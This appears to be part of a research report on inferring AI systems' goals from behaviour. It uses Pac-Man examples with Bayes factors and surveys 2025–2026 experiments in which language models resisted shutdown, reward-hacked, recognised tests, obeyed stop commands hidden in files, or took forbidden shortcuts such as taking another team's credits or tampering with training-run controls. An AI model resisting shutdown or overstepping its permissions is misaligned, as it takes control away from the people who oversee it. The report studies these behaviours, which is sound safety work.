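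Thorstad has since argued against the uniform draw with an example like his earlier one about the old lady, but set in an unfamiliar situation. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino one, however many other misdeeds are possible. He thinks leading AI systems generalise similarly, because they learn relevant features of situations, such as what theft is.

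His argument is a good reason to give the intended goal a large prior, as the observer in the example does. It is less informative about the remaining 10%. An agent that doesn't learn the intended goal has probably still learned from features of its training, so its goal is unlikely to be a random member of the set.

### Which goals training produces

Agents trained in mazes often learn a simple goal that usually coincided with the right one during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner, and varied the share of levels in which it was somewhere else. Agents trained with the standard method, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also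 about 10% in a game with keys and chests. In contrast, 1% was enough when the misleading cue was a dish instead of a corner, and 2% had been enough in an earlier version of CoinRun.

If even a few training levels have the cheese outside the corner, going to the corner is not optimal in every level, so the corner goal is not in the training-compatible set, but the agents learned it anyway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever training tolerates a small shortfall in reward and the levels that distinguish the two goals are rarer than that shortfall. The training-compatible set therefore leaves out some goals that agents learn, and a uniform draw from it gives far too much weight to goals that they don't. They got better results from training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. All of these methods taught the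 right goal when only 1% of levels had the cheese outside the corner.

Earlier training can determine which goal a language model adopts when several fit its later training equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same data, which expressed preferences among cheeses. One model's documents had explained these preferences by a concern for affordability and the other's by pro-American values. They found that each model generalised according to the explanation in its documents.

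Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried something similar with a model that picks ships for trading runs. They trained one version on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. If fine-tuning had drawn a goal uniformly at random from those that fit the examples, the earlier documents would have made no difference.

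The effect was fragile. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the first version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. If an observer doesn't know whether a charter-trained model has seen the conflicting examples, watching it follow the charter once gives her a Bayes factor of 90/13, or about 7, in favour of its not having seen them. She would learn almost nothing by asking it about the charter, because both models endorsed the rules at about the same rate.

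The effect of these documents also depends on the training that follows. In a different model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and the model mostly chose profit, as did a comparison model without the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results, in which the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. An observer therefore can't set a prior from the developer's documents alone.

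Reinforcement learning may instead push a model towards whatever it believes will earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines two models that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the tests, during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had become more sensitive to their beliefs about the grader. If an agent like this resists shutdown, the observer should find out whether it had reason to think staying on would score well.

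*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, 2026) proposes a prior for language models that is far from uniform. On this account, a model first learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training makes some of them more probable as the assistant it plays. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a desire to harm people, because malicious characters are more likely to write such code. This doesn't happen if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since writing it is then innocent. A request to shut down has the opposite effect, making it more suspicious for an agent to stay on.

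If a model that misses its intended goal becomes some other character from its training text, the Bayes factors depend on the share of those characters, weighted by probability, that would resist shutdown. That share could be much lower than 90%. At 20%, the first table gives a factor of 10 in favor of the model having missed the intended goal, and a factor of 5 in favor of each character among the alternatives that would resist. The observer would then learn more about what she was dealing with than the theorem suggests. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely characters explain what a model does, so she should keep some probability for goals that no character has.

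*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* sorts the motives that reinforcement learning favours most strongly into three kinds: seeking reward or something close to it, seeking reward only as a way to gain long-term power, and mixtures of narrower habits that together score well. All three can produce the same behaviour in training. The essay chooses among them in a roughly Bayesian way, using a prior that depends on earlier training, simplicity, speed and the number of goals of each kind. Long-term goals are the most numerous, which favours power-seeking motives, but a commenter objected that such counts mean nothing unless they reflect how neural networks learn. A preference for speed favours the habits, because the agent does not have to work out how each action serves a distant goal.

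Good behaviour is also weaker evidence about an agent's goal if the agent might want long-term power. In the worked example, seeing the agent shut down when it should lowers the probability that it has a random goal from 10% to 1.1%. This assumes that an agent with a random goal would usually avoid shutdown. If it suspects a test and shuts down as reliably as an agent with the intended goal would, to protect its chances of later deployment, the Bayes factor is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

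## A Pac-Man player who makes mistakes

Most of the Bayes factors so far assume that the agent always takes the best action available. Real agents get distracted, search badly or settle for something good enough. Turner and Tadepalli prove that many such agents still tend to survive. For players ranging from optimal to random, at least twice as many reward functions in every orbit favour the fruits as favour the ghost.

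This shared tendency isn't enough to calculate a Bayes factor, because the observer also has to know how the player's behaviour varies with his goal. In the next table the rewards are again 10, 5 and 0, and "death is worst" means the ghost is worth 0. The decision rules are Turner and Tadepalli's. The averages and Bayes factors are original calculations, as are the other unattributed figures in this section.

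| How Pac-Man picks an outcome | Survives if death is best | Survives if death is in the middle | Survives if death is worst | Average | Factor for "death is worst" over "death is best" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| Draws two at random (perhaps the same one twice) and takes the better | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% | 2 |
| At random among those worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 2 |
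| Usually the better ones (Boltzmann, temperature 1) | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.995% | 67% | 148 |
| Always the best | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% | Unbounded |
| Always the worst | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0 |

The average is the same in every row because nothing about an outcome except its reward affects these players' choices. Each outcome therefore has a one-in-three chance over the six equally likely assignments of rewards. Two of the three outcomes are fruits, so the average chance of a fruit is two in three.

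The random player reaches a fruit two times in three whatever his goal, so his survival reveals nothing about it. With nine fruits he would survive nine times in ten, and his survival would still reveal nothing. A player who always picks the worst outcome survives as often as the optimal player, but his survival shows that death is not his worst outcome. An observer who knows only that Pac-Man tends to survive can't tell whether this should make her think he values death more or less.

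An option can also be more likely than another under most goals without being more likely overall. A reader of Turner and Tadepalli's paper constructed an agent with three options, A, B and C, and three possible goals. The agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 under the first goal, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 under the second, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 under the third. A is more likely than B under two of the goals, B is more likely than C under two, and C is more likely than A under two. Yet if the goals are equally likely, each option has an overall probability of 1/3. The observer needs to average the probabilities across the goals, because counting the goals that favour an option ignores how strongly they favour it.

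### Mistakes at the fork

Turner and Tadepalli's players choose among final outcomes, while a player who makes a mistake at the fork chooses between two moves. They note in a footnote that turning a steering wheel at random isn't the same as driving to a random destination. A Pac-Man who turns at random survives half the time, rather than the two thirds he would if he picked a final outcome at random.

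To model the fork, we can use the noisy rule from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with its rationality parameter β. Pac-Man goes right with probability

Pr(right) = σ(β × (value of going right − value of going left))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at x = 0. Going left is worth the ghost's reward, and going right is worth the reward of the better fruit.

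Let the rewards be 1, 0.5 and 0. Going right is better by 1 if death is worst and by 0.5 if death is in the middle, and it is worse by 0.5 if death is best. Under a symmetric prior, the probability of survival is therefore

q = (σ(β) + σ(β/2) + σ(−β/2))/3 = (1 + σ(β))/3

because σ(β/2) and σ(−β/2) add up to 1.

| β | Goes right if death is worst | Goes right if death is in the middle | Goes right if death is best | q | "Worst" against "best" | "Worst" against a generic goal | Bits the observer expects to gain |
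|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 57.7% | 1.94 | 1.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 11.9% | 66.1% | 8.24 | 1.49 | 0.53 |
| Infinity | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | Unbounded | 1.5 | 0.92 |

Mistakes make survival less likely, which raises 1/q from 1.5 for the optimal player to 1.73 at β = 1. Survival doesn't become more informative, though, because no goal now makes going right certain. No goal therefore reaches the limit, and the largest Bayes factor for any goal is 1.27. The lower bound on q that we derived from the counting theorem also fails here. Under four of the six reward functions, the player is still more likely to go right at β = 1, but only weakly, so q is well below two thirds.

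A turn towards the ghost loses more of its value as evidence. If the player is optimal, the turn favours a ghost-lover over a player with a generic goal by a factor of 3. The factor falls to 2.60 at β = 4 and to only 1.47 at β = 1, because the player may have turned by mistake. The observer should therefore be careful about crediting an AI system for passing up power if the system often passes up things it wants.

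In one respect, a fallible player's right turn reveals more than an optimal player's. An optimal player is certain to turn right whether death is the worst outcome or the middle one, so his turn is not evidence for either hypothesis. A fallible player has more to lose from a mistake if death is worst, so he turns right more often in that case. The Bayes factor favoring "death is worst" over "death is in the middle" is 1.17 at β = 1, peaks at 1.21 near β = 1.76, and falls back to 1 as β goes to infinity.

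### Ten right turns in a row

Suppose Pac-Man repeatedly reaches the same fork with the same reward function. If he plays optimally, his first turn to the right rules out a reward function that favors the ghost. Later right turns are then certain, so each has a Bayes factor of 1. If he makes mistakes independently each time, every turn adds some evidence. The table gives the factor for "death is worst" against a generic goal.

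| Right turns, with no left turns | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.90 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The limit is 3 because "death is worst" had a prior probability of one third. At β = 1, a player should go the wrong way 38% of the time if death ranks in the middle and 27% of the time if it ranks worst, so ten turns without an error suggest that death ranks worst. At β = 4, the same ten turns are weaker evidence, because the player would make few mistakes even if death ranked in the middle.

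A perfect run is unusual at β = 1. If Pac-Man goes right seven times and left three times, the Bayes factor for "death is worst" against a generic goal is 1.49, slightly less than the factor from a single right turn by an optimal player.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in general form, for an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the agent is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average shortfall against the best choice shrinks towards zero, she can infer its preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing else about its preferences. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, she can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state. According to the paper, a learner could follow the rule exactly only if it already knew the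 value of every action, which it usually doesn't.

Learning can also limit what a single choice reveals. Montezuma's Revenge opens with five possible moves. Turner and Tadepalli describe an algorithm that tries moves, records their rewards and then exploits the best. In a simplified version, the agent tries k different moves at random and sticks with the best. If it settles on climbing down the ladder, that choice favors the hypothesis that climbing down has the highest reward over a generic goal by a factor of k. This factor ranges from 1, which is no evidence, if the agent has tried only one move, to 5 if it has tried them all.

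### Mistakes that share a cause

These figures for repeated turns assume that the player's mistakes are independent, but people's errors often follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, warn that repeated suboptimal actions mislead an observer who assumes errors are independent.

Suppose Pac-Man turns left ten times. At β = 1, each turn favours "death is best" over "death is worst" by a factor of 2.31, and ten turns together give a factor of about 4,400. If the observer had allowed a 1% chance, whatever his goal, that his joystick was stuck to the left, the factor would fall to 1.9. Ten left turns are so improbable with a working joystick, even for a player who ranks death best, that a stuck joystick becomes the main explanation under either goal.

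The same caution applies to an AI system that keeps asking for more permissions because of a single habit it picked up in training.

### Clumsy, or in love with the ghost?

An observer rarely knows in advance how competent an agent is. Suppose she thinks Pac-Man is equally likely to play optimally or turn at random, whatever his goal.

| Hypothesis | Before he moves | After he goes right | After he goes left |
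|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, and death is best | 16.7% | 0% | 40% |
| Optimal, and death isn't best | 33.3% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Random, and death is best | 16.7% | 14.3% | 20% |
| Random, and death isn't best | 33.3% | 28.6% | 40% |

After a left turn, she thinks there is a 60% chance that he loves the ghost and a 60% chance that he moves at random. These two probabilities now depend on each other. If she learns that he is an expert, and so doesn't move at random, the probability that he loves the ghost rises to 100%. If she learns that he is a beginner who moves at random, it falls back to one third.

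A right turn favours optimal play over random play by a factor of 1.33, or 1.8 with nine fruits. In the nine-fruit case, given optimal play, the turn can favour a particular goal over a generic one by at most a factor of 1.11. After ten right turns, the factor for optimal over random play is about 920, but the maximum factor for a goal is still 1.11. So when a behaviour is optimal for nearly every goal, carrying it out successfully can be excellent evidence that an agent is competent but almost no evidence of what it wants.

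The Boltzmann rule represents a player's degree of competence by β, which appears only as a multiplier of differences in value. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that, in competitive games where players follow a similar rule, we can't distinguish a very rational player with little at stake from a very irrational one with a lot at stake. If we multiply every reward by ten and divide the player's rationality by ten, his behaviour stays exactly the same.

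The observer can therefore infer the stakes from Pac-Man's frequent errors only if she knows β. If she doesn't, she can't even infer from his choices at the fork where he ranks death. In the table below, a negative β means the player tends to choose the worse option.

| Where he ranks death | β | Goes right | Eats his more usual fruit, once he is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
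| Middle | 2 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| Best | −2 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

We could tell these three players apart by watching which fruit they eat, but not by watching them at the fork, even ten thousand times, because a choice between fruits has different stakes from a choice between life and death. A player who ranks death between his two fruits has more at stake when choosing a fruit than when avoiding a ghost, so he should pick his preferred fruit more reliably than he avoids ghosts.

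If β is unknown, the run of ten right turns is also evidence about Pac-Man's skill. Its probability is 1.7% at β = 1 and 37% at β = 4, so it favours the better player by a factor of 21. If the observer started with even odds between these two values of β, the Bayes factor for "death is worst" is 2.26, so she has learned more about Pac-Man's skill than about whether death is his worst outcome.

Another way to separate goals from competence is to determine one of them independently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a server who earns a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Since we know what the server wants, we can use the server's choices to study their beliefs. The same paper shows that, without prior restrictions, even noisy choices can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. These include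 functions that reward an agent for holding resources and then penalize it a step later.

### Can simplicity separate goals from competence?

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to recover an agent's goal, even though "he wants the cherry and plays well" seems a simpler and better account of a right turn than "he wants the ghost and does the opposite of what he wants".

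They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They write the likelihood that an observer needs as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior over planners, P(p), this likelihood is undefined, and so is every Bayes factor that contains it. Nor can behaviour supply the missing prior. For any policy and any reward function at all, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

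Armstrong and Mindermann then give each pair a simplicity prior, based on the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a Pac-Man who always goes right, at least three very short explanations are available:

- He wants nothing, and his planner says "go right" whatever his reward function.
- His reward function pays 1 for going right and 0 for going left, and he takes the larger payment.
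- His reward function charges him 1 for going right and nothing for going left, and he takes the smaller payment.

They prove that such degenerate pairs are always almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Running the planner from the shortest compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into one of the three explanations above. If the programming language can express these steps in a small number of bits, c, the degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair.

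A similar trick reverses the goal, using a planner −p that treats every reward function as its negative. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and its description is about as long. But (p, R) describes an agent that pursues R competently, while (−p, −R) describes one that wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Because the policies are identical, the Bayes factor between the two pairs is 1 for any behaviour we could observe.

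Suppose an observer thinks there is a 95% chance that Pac-Man always chooses the best outcome and a 5% chance that he always chooses the worst. If he goes right, the Bayes factor for "death is worst" over "death is best" is 0.95/0.05 = 19. It stays at 19 however many times he goes right, because her prior over planners limits how much she can learn about his goal.

This ceiling may be high in practice, because "about as long" allows a difference of up to c bits. If the reversed pair is 10 bits longer, the simplicity prior makes it about a thousand times less probable. But the theorem doesn't establish which pair is longer, and "take the smallest" is no harder to program than "take the largest".

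Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account we would call reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify which of a person's choices are biased and by how much, for instance why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. These judgements differ between cultures, and one person's can change from day to day. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments for this conjecture but don't prove it.

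One critic objected that the same argument would stop physicists from using simplicity to find the laws of nature, because a degenerate physics could have empty initial conditions and a single law listing everything that ever happens. The critic also pointed out a gap in the argument. A reasonable account of a person may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to be built from that account.

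Armstrong answered that the reasonable account looks simple to us only because people are born with a talent for understanding other people, which is very hard to write as code. He agreed that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but expected others nearly as bad to take their place. The reversed pair remains a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

The critic has identified a real gap, and the conjecture needs a better argument than the paper gives. The dispute matters less for predicting whether an agent will resist shutdown tomorrow in circumstances like today's, since every compatible pair gives the same prediction. It matters a great deal for predicting what the agent would do with better planning, because improving the planner of (p, R) and improving the planner of (−p, −R) lead to opposite results.

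Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Someone observing an AI system has less reason to trust her assumptions, since they come from experience with people.

### Turner's doubts about optimal agents

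Turner came to think that optimality was the wrong starting point for predicting trained networks. In 2022 he argued that a trained agent doesn't optimise reward. In the kind of training he had in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an engineer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for spotting and moving rubbish, but doesn't necessarily make the robot want someone to press the button.

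Suppose training has always rewarded Pac-Man for going right, and he now does so out of habit at every fork. His right turn is equally probable whatever reward function we assign to the outcomes, so the Bayes factor between any two reward functions is 1. The turn is evidence about what training reinforced, not about his goals. An observer who assumed optimal play would instead calculate a Bayes factor of 1.5 against a generic goal.

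Turner also came to see people and AI systems as having many drives that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal. If he is right, we can't simply multiply Bayes factors from different situations. If we watched Pac-Man escape ghosts ten times, we would learn about whatever drive ghosts activate in him, but perhaps nothing about how he will behave around fruit.

These views changed Turner's opinion of his own theorems. When another researcher told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, because they are impossibly complex for anything like the real world, Turner defended the focus on them as a simplification to build on. He argued that if staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, a reasonably intelligent agent will notice this even if it is far from optimal. He later added a note saying that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had made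 his work much less useful. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper on optimal policies, in case it misled people about how trained agents behave. He had been happier with the paper on retargetability because it doesn't need optimal agents.

He now rejects counting arguments about trained networks more generally, and has jokingly called the ones in two of his own papers irrelevant. He endorses a comparison with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, but the network generalised. Like the result for the mouse in the maze, this is strong evidence against the assumption that training picks uniformly at random from everything that fits the training data.

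Turner's early defence of the theorems still has some force. In the Boltzmann table, q is almost the same at β = 4 as for an optimal player, so a moderately competent agent with one of these goals would survive nearly as often. His later objection is more damaging to an observer's calculations, because it concerns whether such goals, and a symmetric prior over them, describe trained networks at all. He has revised one part of the 2022 argument and now thinks it more likely that training could make language models seek reward, because they already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect this to happen spontaneously.

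### Programs that infer goals

An observer who doubts both optimality and the Boltzmann rule could ask a language model what a person with a given goal would probably do. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) uses this approach for a robot that helps a person build something without knowing the target design. A language model generates plausible human actions for each candidate design, and the system updates its beliefs by comparing them with what the person did. The system therefore doesn't have to compute an optimal policy for every design. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the language model's predictions about people serve as the prior over planners. That prior is reasonable for a human partner, but we have less reason to expect it to fit an unfamiliar AI agent.

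Language models can also identify uninformative actions. In one block-stacking problem in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model given a single move assigned every candidate goal the same likelihood, a Bayes factor of 1 between any two goals. In another case, a model narrowed 21 candidates to 8. If all 21 had been equally likely beforehand and the other 13 were impossible, the probability of each remaining goal would have risen by a factor of 2.6, or 1.4 bits.

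Watching an agent for longer makes its goal easier to identify, but often not enough to get it right. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often four models named an agent's goal correctly after seeing part of its path. With agents that were new to it, the most accurate model was right 12% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half, 60% after nine tenths and 57% after the whole path. We would expect slow progress early on if an agent's first steps serve many goals, although a difficult task or a weak model could produce the same pattern.

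A language model agent may be wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as against the real environment. Suppose the ghost is on the left, and Pac-Man plays optimally but has a 10% chance of believing it is on the right. Going right then favours "death is worst" over "death is best" by a factor of 9. If his belief stays the same, going right ten times still gives a factor of 9, because a false belief doesn't average out as random slips do. If the observer could inspect his beliefs and confirm that he knew where the ghost was, a single right turn would rule out "death is best".

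## Language models that resisted shutdown or took computing power

Experimenters can put the same language model in the same situation thousands of times, so an observer can measure some likelihoods instead of deriving them. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly by telling a model to shut down during a task. The rates below come from their experiments, and the Bayes factors are this report's own calculations.

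A model that doesn't stop may value its own continuation, which is the explanation that worries people. It may instead be resisting to finish its task (instrumental convergence on a small scale), having misjudged which of its instructions matters more. Or it may be imitating behavior in its training text, such as people protecting themselves and one another.

### A maths test with a shutdown in the middle

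Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

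If a model that values its continuation would resist shutdown 95% of the time, and a model that only wants to finish the problems would resist 90% of the time, then seeing a model resist has a Bayes factor of 1.06, which is only slight evidence that it values its continuation.

A clear instruction to allow shutdown is a better test, because it should affect a confused model more than one that strongly values continuing to run. Thorstad reports that a prompt telling the models to comply cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Suppose an observer expects a confused model to resist such an instruction 5% of the time, and a model that values continuing to run to resist it 70% of the time. Resistance then favours the hypothesis that the model values continuing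 to run by a factor of 14, and compliance favours confusion by a factor of 3.2.

She also needs to know what the prompt was. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time when the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes an instruction with the same phrase but reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Schlatter and colleagues varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, so the two figures probably come from different versions. If so, seeing Grok 4 resist favours the second version over the first by a factor of nearly 50, which is evidence about the prompt rather than the model's goal.

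Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, tests the confusion explanation in a similar environment. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of that environment. They used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues, counting anything except an immediate shutdown as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first.

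| What the model was told | Didn't comply at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 93% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 16% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 0% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 0% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 0% |

The last two rows best distinguish between the explanations. A model that valued its continuation should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped and replaced. So should a model imitating stories about rebellious machines, since that version most resembles them. Once a model has submitted its answers, shutdown no longer threatens the task but still ends the model. The researchers ran the versions with clear priority, replacement and late shutdown on o3 and o4-mini too, 500 times each, and saw no resistance.

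Doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge caused many of the remaining delays. This doubt appears in Gemini's written reasoning in 89% of the non-compliant runs in the second row, or about 14 of the 16 percentage points. The model delayed without it in just under 2% of all runs.

A commenter objected that none of this shows that the models lack convergent reasoning. They may recognise that staying on helps them achieve their goals but care more about explicit instructions, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help a model achieve its goals. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow kind of instrumental convergence (shutdown would stop this task) from a general kind (training has made the model protect itself whatever it is doing), and no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the general kind. The commenter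 thought a model only has to think harder to get from the narrow kind to the general kind.

### What a thousand compliant runs rule out

A model that resists shutdown 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of never resisting in 1,000 runs. How strongly 1,000 runs without resistance count against a preference for survival therefore depends on how often the observer expected a model with that preference to defy a clear instruction. The table compares such a model with one that would never defy the instruction, assuming the observer considers every rate within each range equally likely.

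| Expected rate of resistance if the model values its continuation | Factor against this hypothesis after 1,000 compliant runs |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 1,001 |
| 0 to 10% | 100 |
| 0 to 1% | 10 |
| 0 to 0.1% | 1.6 |

No agreed prior selects one of these rows, so the experiment has no agreed Bayes factor. Google DeepMind's researchers themselves say the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

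The calculation also treats the runs as independent. If Gemini recognised the test and would have complied whatever its goals, all 1,000 runs would have had the same result. If the observer gives that a probability of 20%, the factor can't exceed 5, even in the first row and with a million runs.

Shutdown tests may be easy to recognise. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to estimate the probability that various transcripts came from tests. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for transcripts based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Transcripts based on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 with it. The same models gave genuine deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so on average they rated the full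 SWE-chat tests about as likely to be tests as real use, at least when judging as outside readers.

### Sixty-three thousand shutdown requests

Biyani and colleagues used these transcripts to test seven models from 2026. They cut each transcript off at ten points, inserted one of six shutdown requests, and recorded what the model did next. They also gave the models a tool for checking that a request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

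The theorems about shutdown put the probability of avoiding it at one half or more, which limits the Bayes factor for resistance to 2. The seven models here resisted at an average rate of about 1.9%, so for an observer who expects the next model to resemble them, the limit is about 50. Developers train these models to follow instructions, which the theorems don't cover, so for now refusing to shut down is unusual and could reveal a good deal about a model's goals.

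Each set of tasks gives the models different goals to pursue, so the rates are also direct estimates of likelihoods under different assigned goals. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 0.9% of the time on SWE-bench and 11.7% of the time on Terminal-Bench. If an observer sees it carry on and doesn't know which kind of task it has, that favours a Terminal-Bench task by a factor of 13. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, with rates of 3.6% and 8.5%, the factor is only 2.4. (Part of the difference may come from the setup, because Biyani and colleagues used different interfaces and scoring rules for the two benchmarks.)

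Before adding the checking tool, the researchers ran the same requests as plain text, which the models couldn't verify. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results for five of the models. The last column shows how strongly a failure to stop favours the hypothesis that the model couldn't check the request.

| Model | Didn't comply, with a check | Didn't comply, without one (95% interval) | Factor for "no check" |
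|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% (42.3–52.7%) | 4.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% (24.4–33.8%) | 7.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% (17.3–29.3%) | Over 400 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% (1.7–6.0%) | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% (4.3–9.3%) | 0.8 |

A model that valued its continuation would have a reason to resist in both conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier runs interrupted each task at one point per request instead of ten, but a confounder would have to be very large to explain the gap for Fable 5. If Fable 5 ignores a shutdown request, the observer should first ask whether the model could tell who sent the request.

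Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses (about 0.9% of all responses) came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown but asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". About a quarter of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat put the task first, and another 8% said it was nearly finished. Such statements are only moderately good evidence of why models didn't comply, because a model's account of its reasons may be wrong, and more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason at all.

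On all three sets of tasks, models resisted least when they were told that their task had been cancelled and their changes wouldn't be used. On SWE-chat, they ignored this request 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. The difference is hard to explain by a desire to survive, because neither request mentions shutting the model down. But a model whose goal is to finish useful work has less reason to continue after a cancellation. Resistance on SWE-bench also fits this explanation, rising from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, though, resistance peaked in the middle.

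Stopping when told to can also be weak evidence that a model respects its operator. Biyani and colleagues also hid shutdown requests in files that the models read while working, where a model ought to ignore them. When the models had no way to check whether a request was genuine, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 hidden requests, and Qwen stopped for none. Gemini had also obeyed 96% of the unverified requests that were meant to be genuine, so it was only 1.2 times as likely to stop for a genuine request as for a hidden one. It seems to obey any text that says stop, whether or not the text comes from its operator.

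### When the honest route is blocked

Other experiments give models a chance to gain resources or control. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model that needs more cloud credits can request an extension or take another team's credits without approval. In another, it can tamper with the controls that are about to end a training run.

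Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The researchers changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each. The counts in the middle four rows below are calculated from the published percentage differences.

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, with the official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same as the first, but the rule is vague | 14 |
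| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden but useful, with the official route blocked | 37 |

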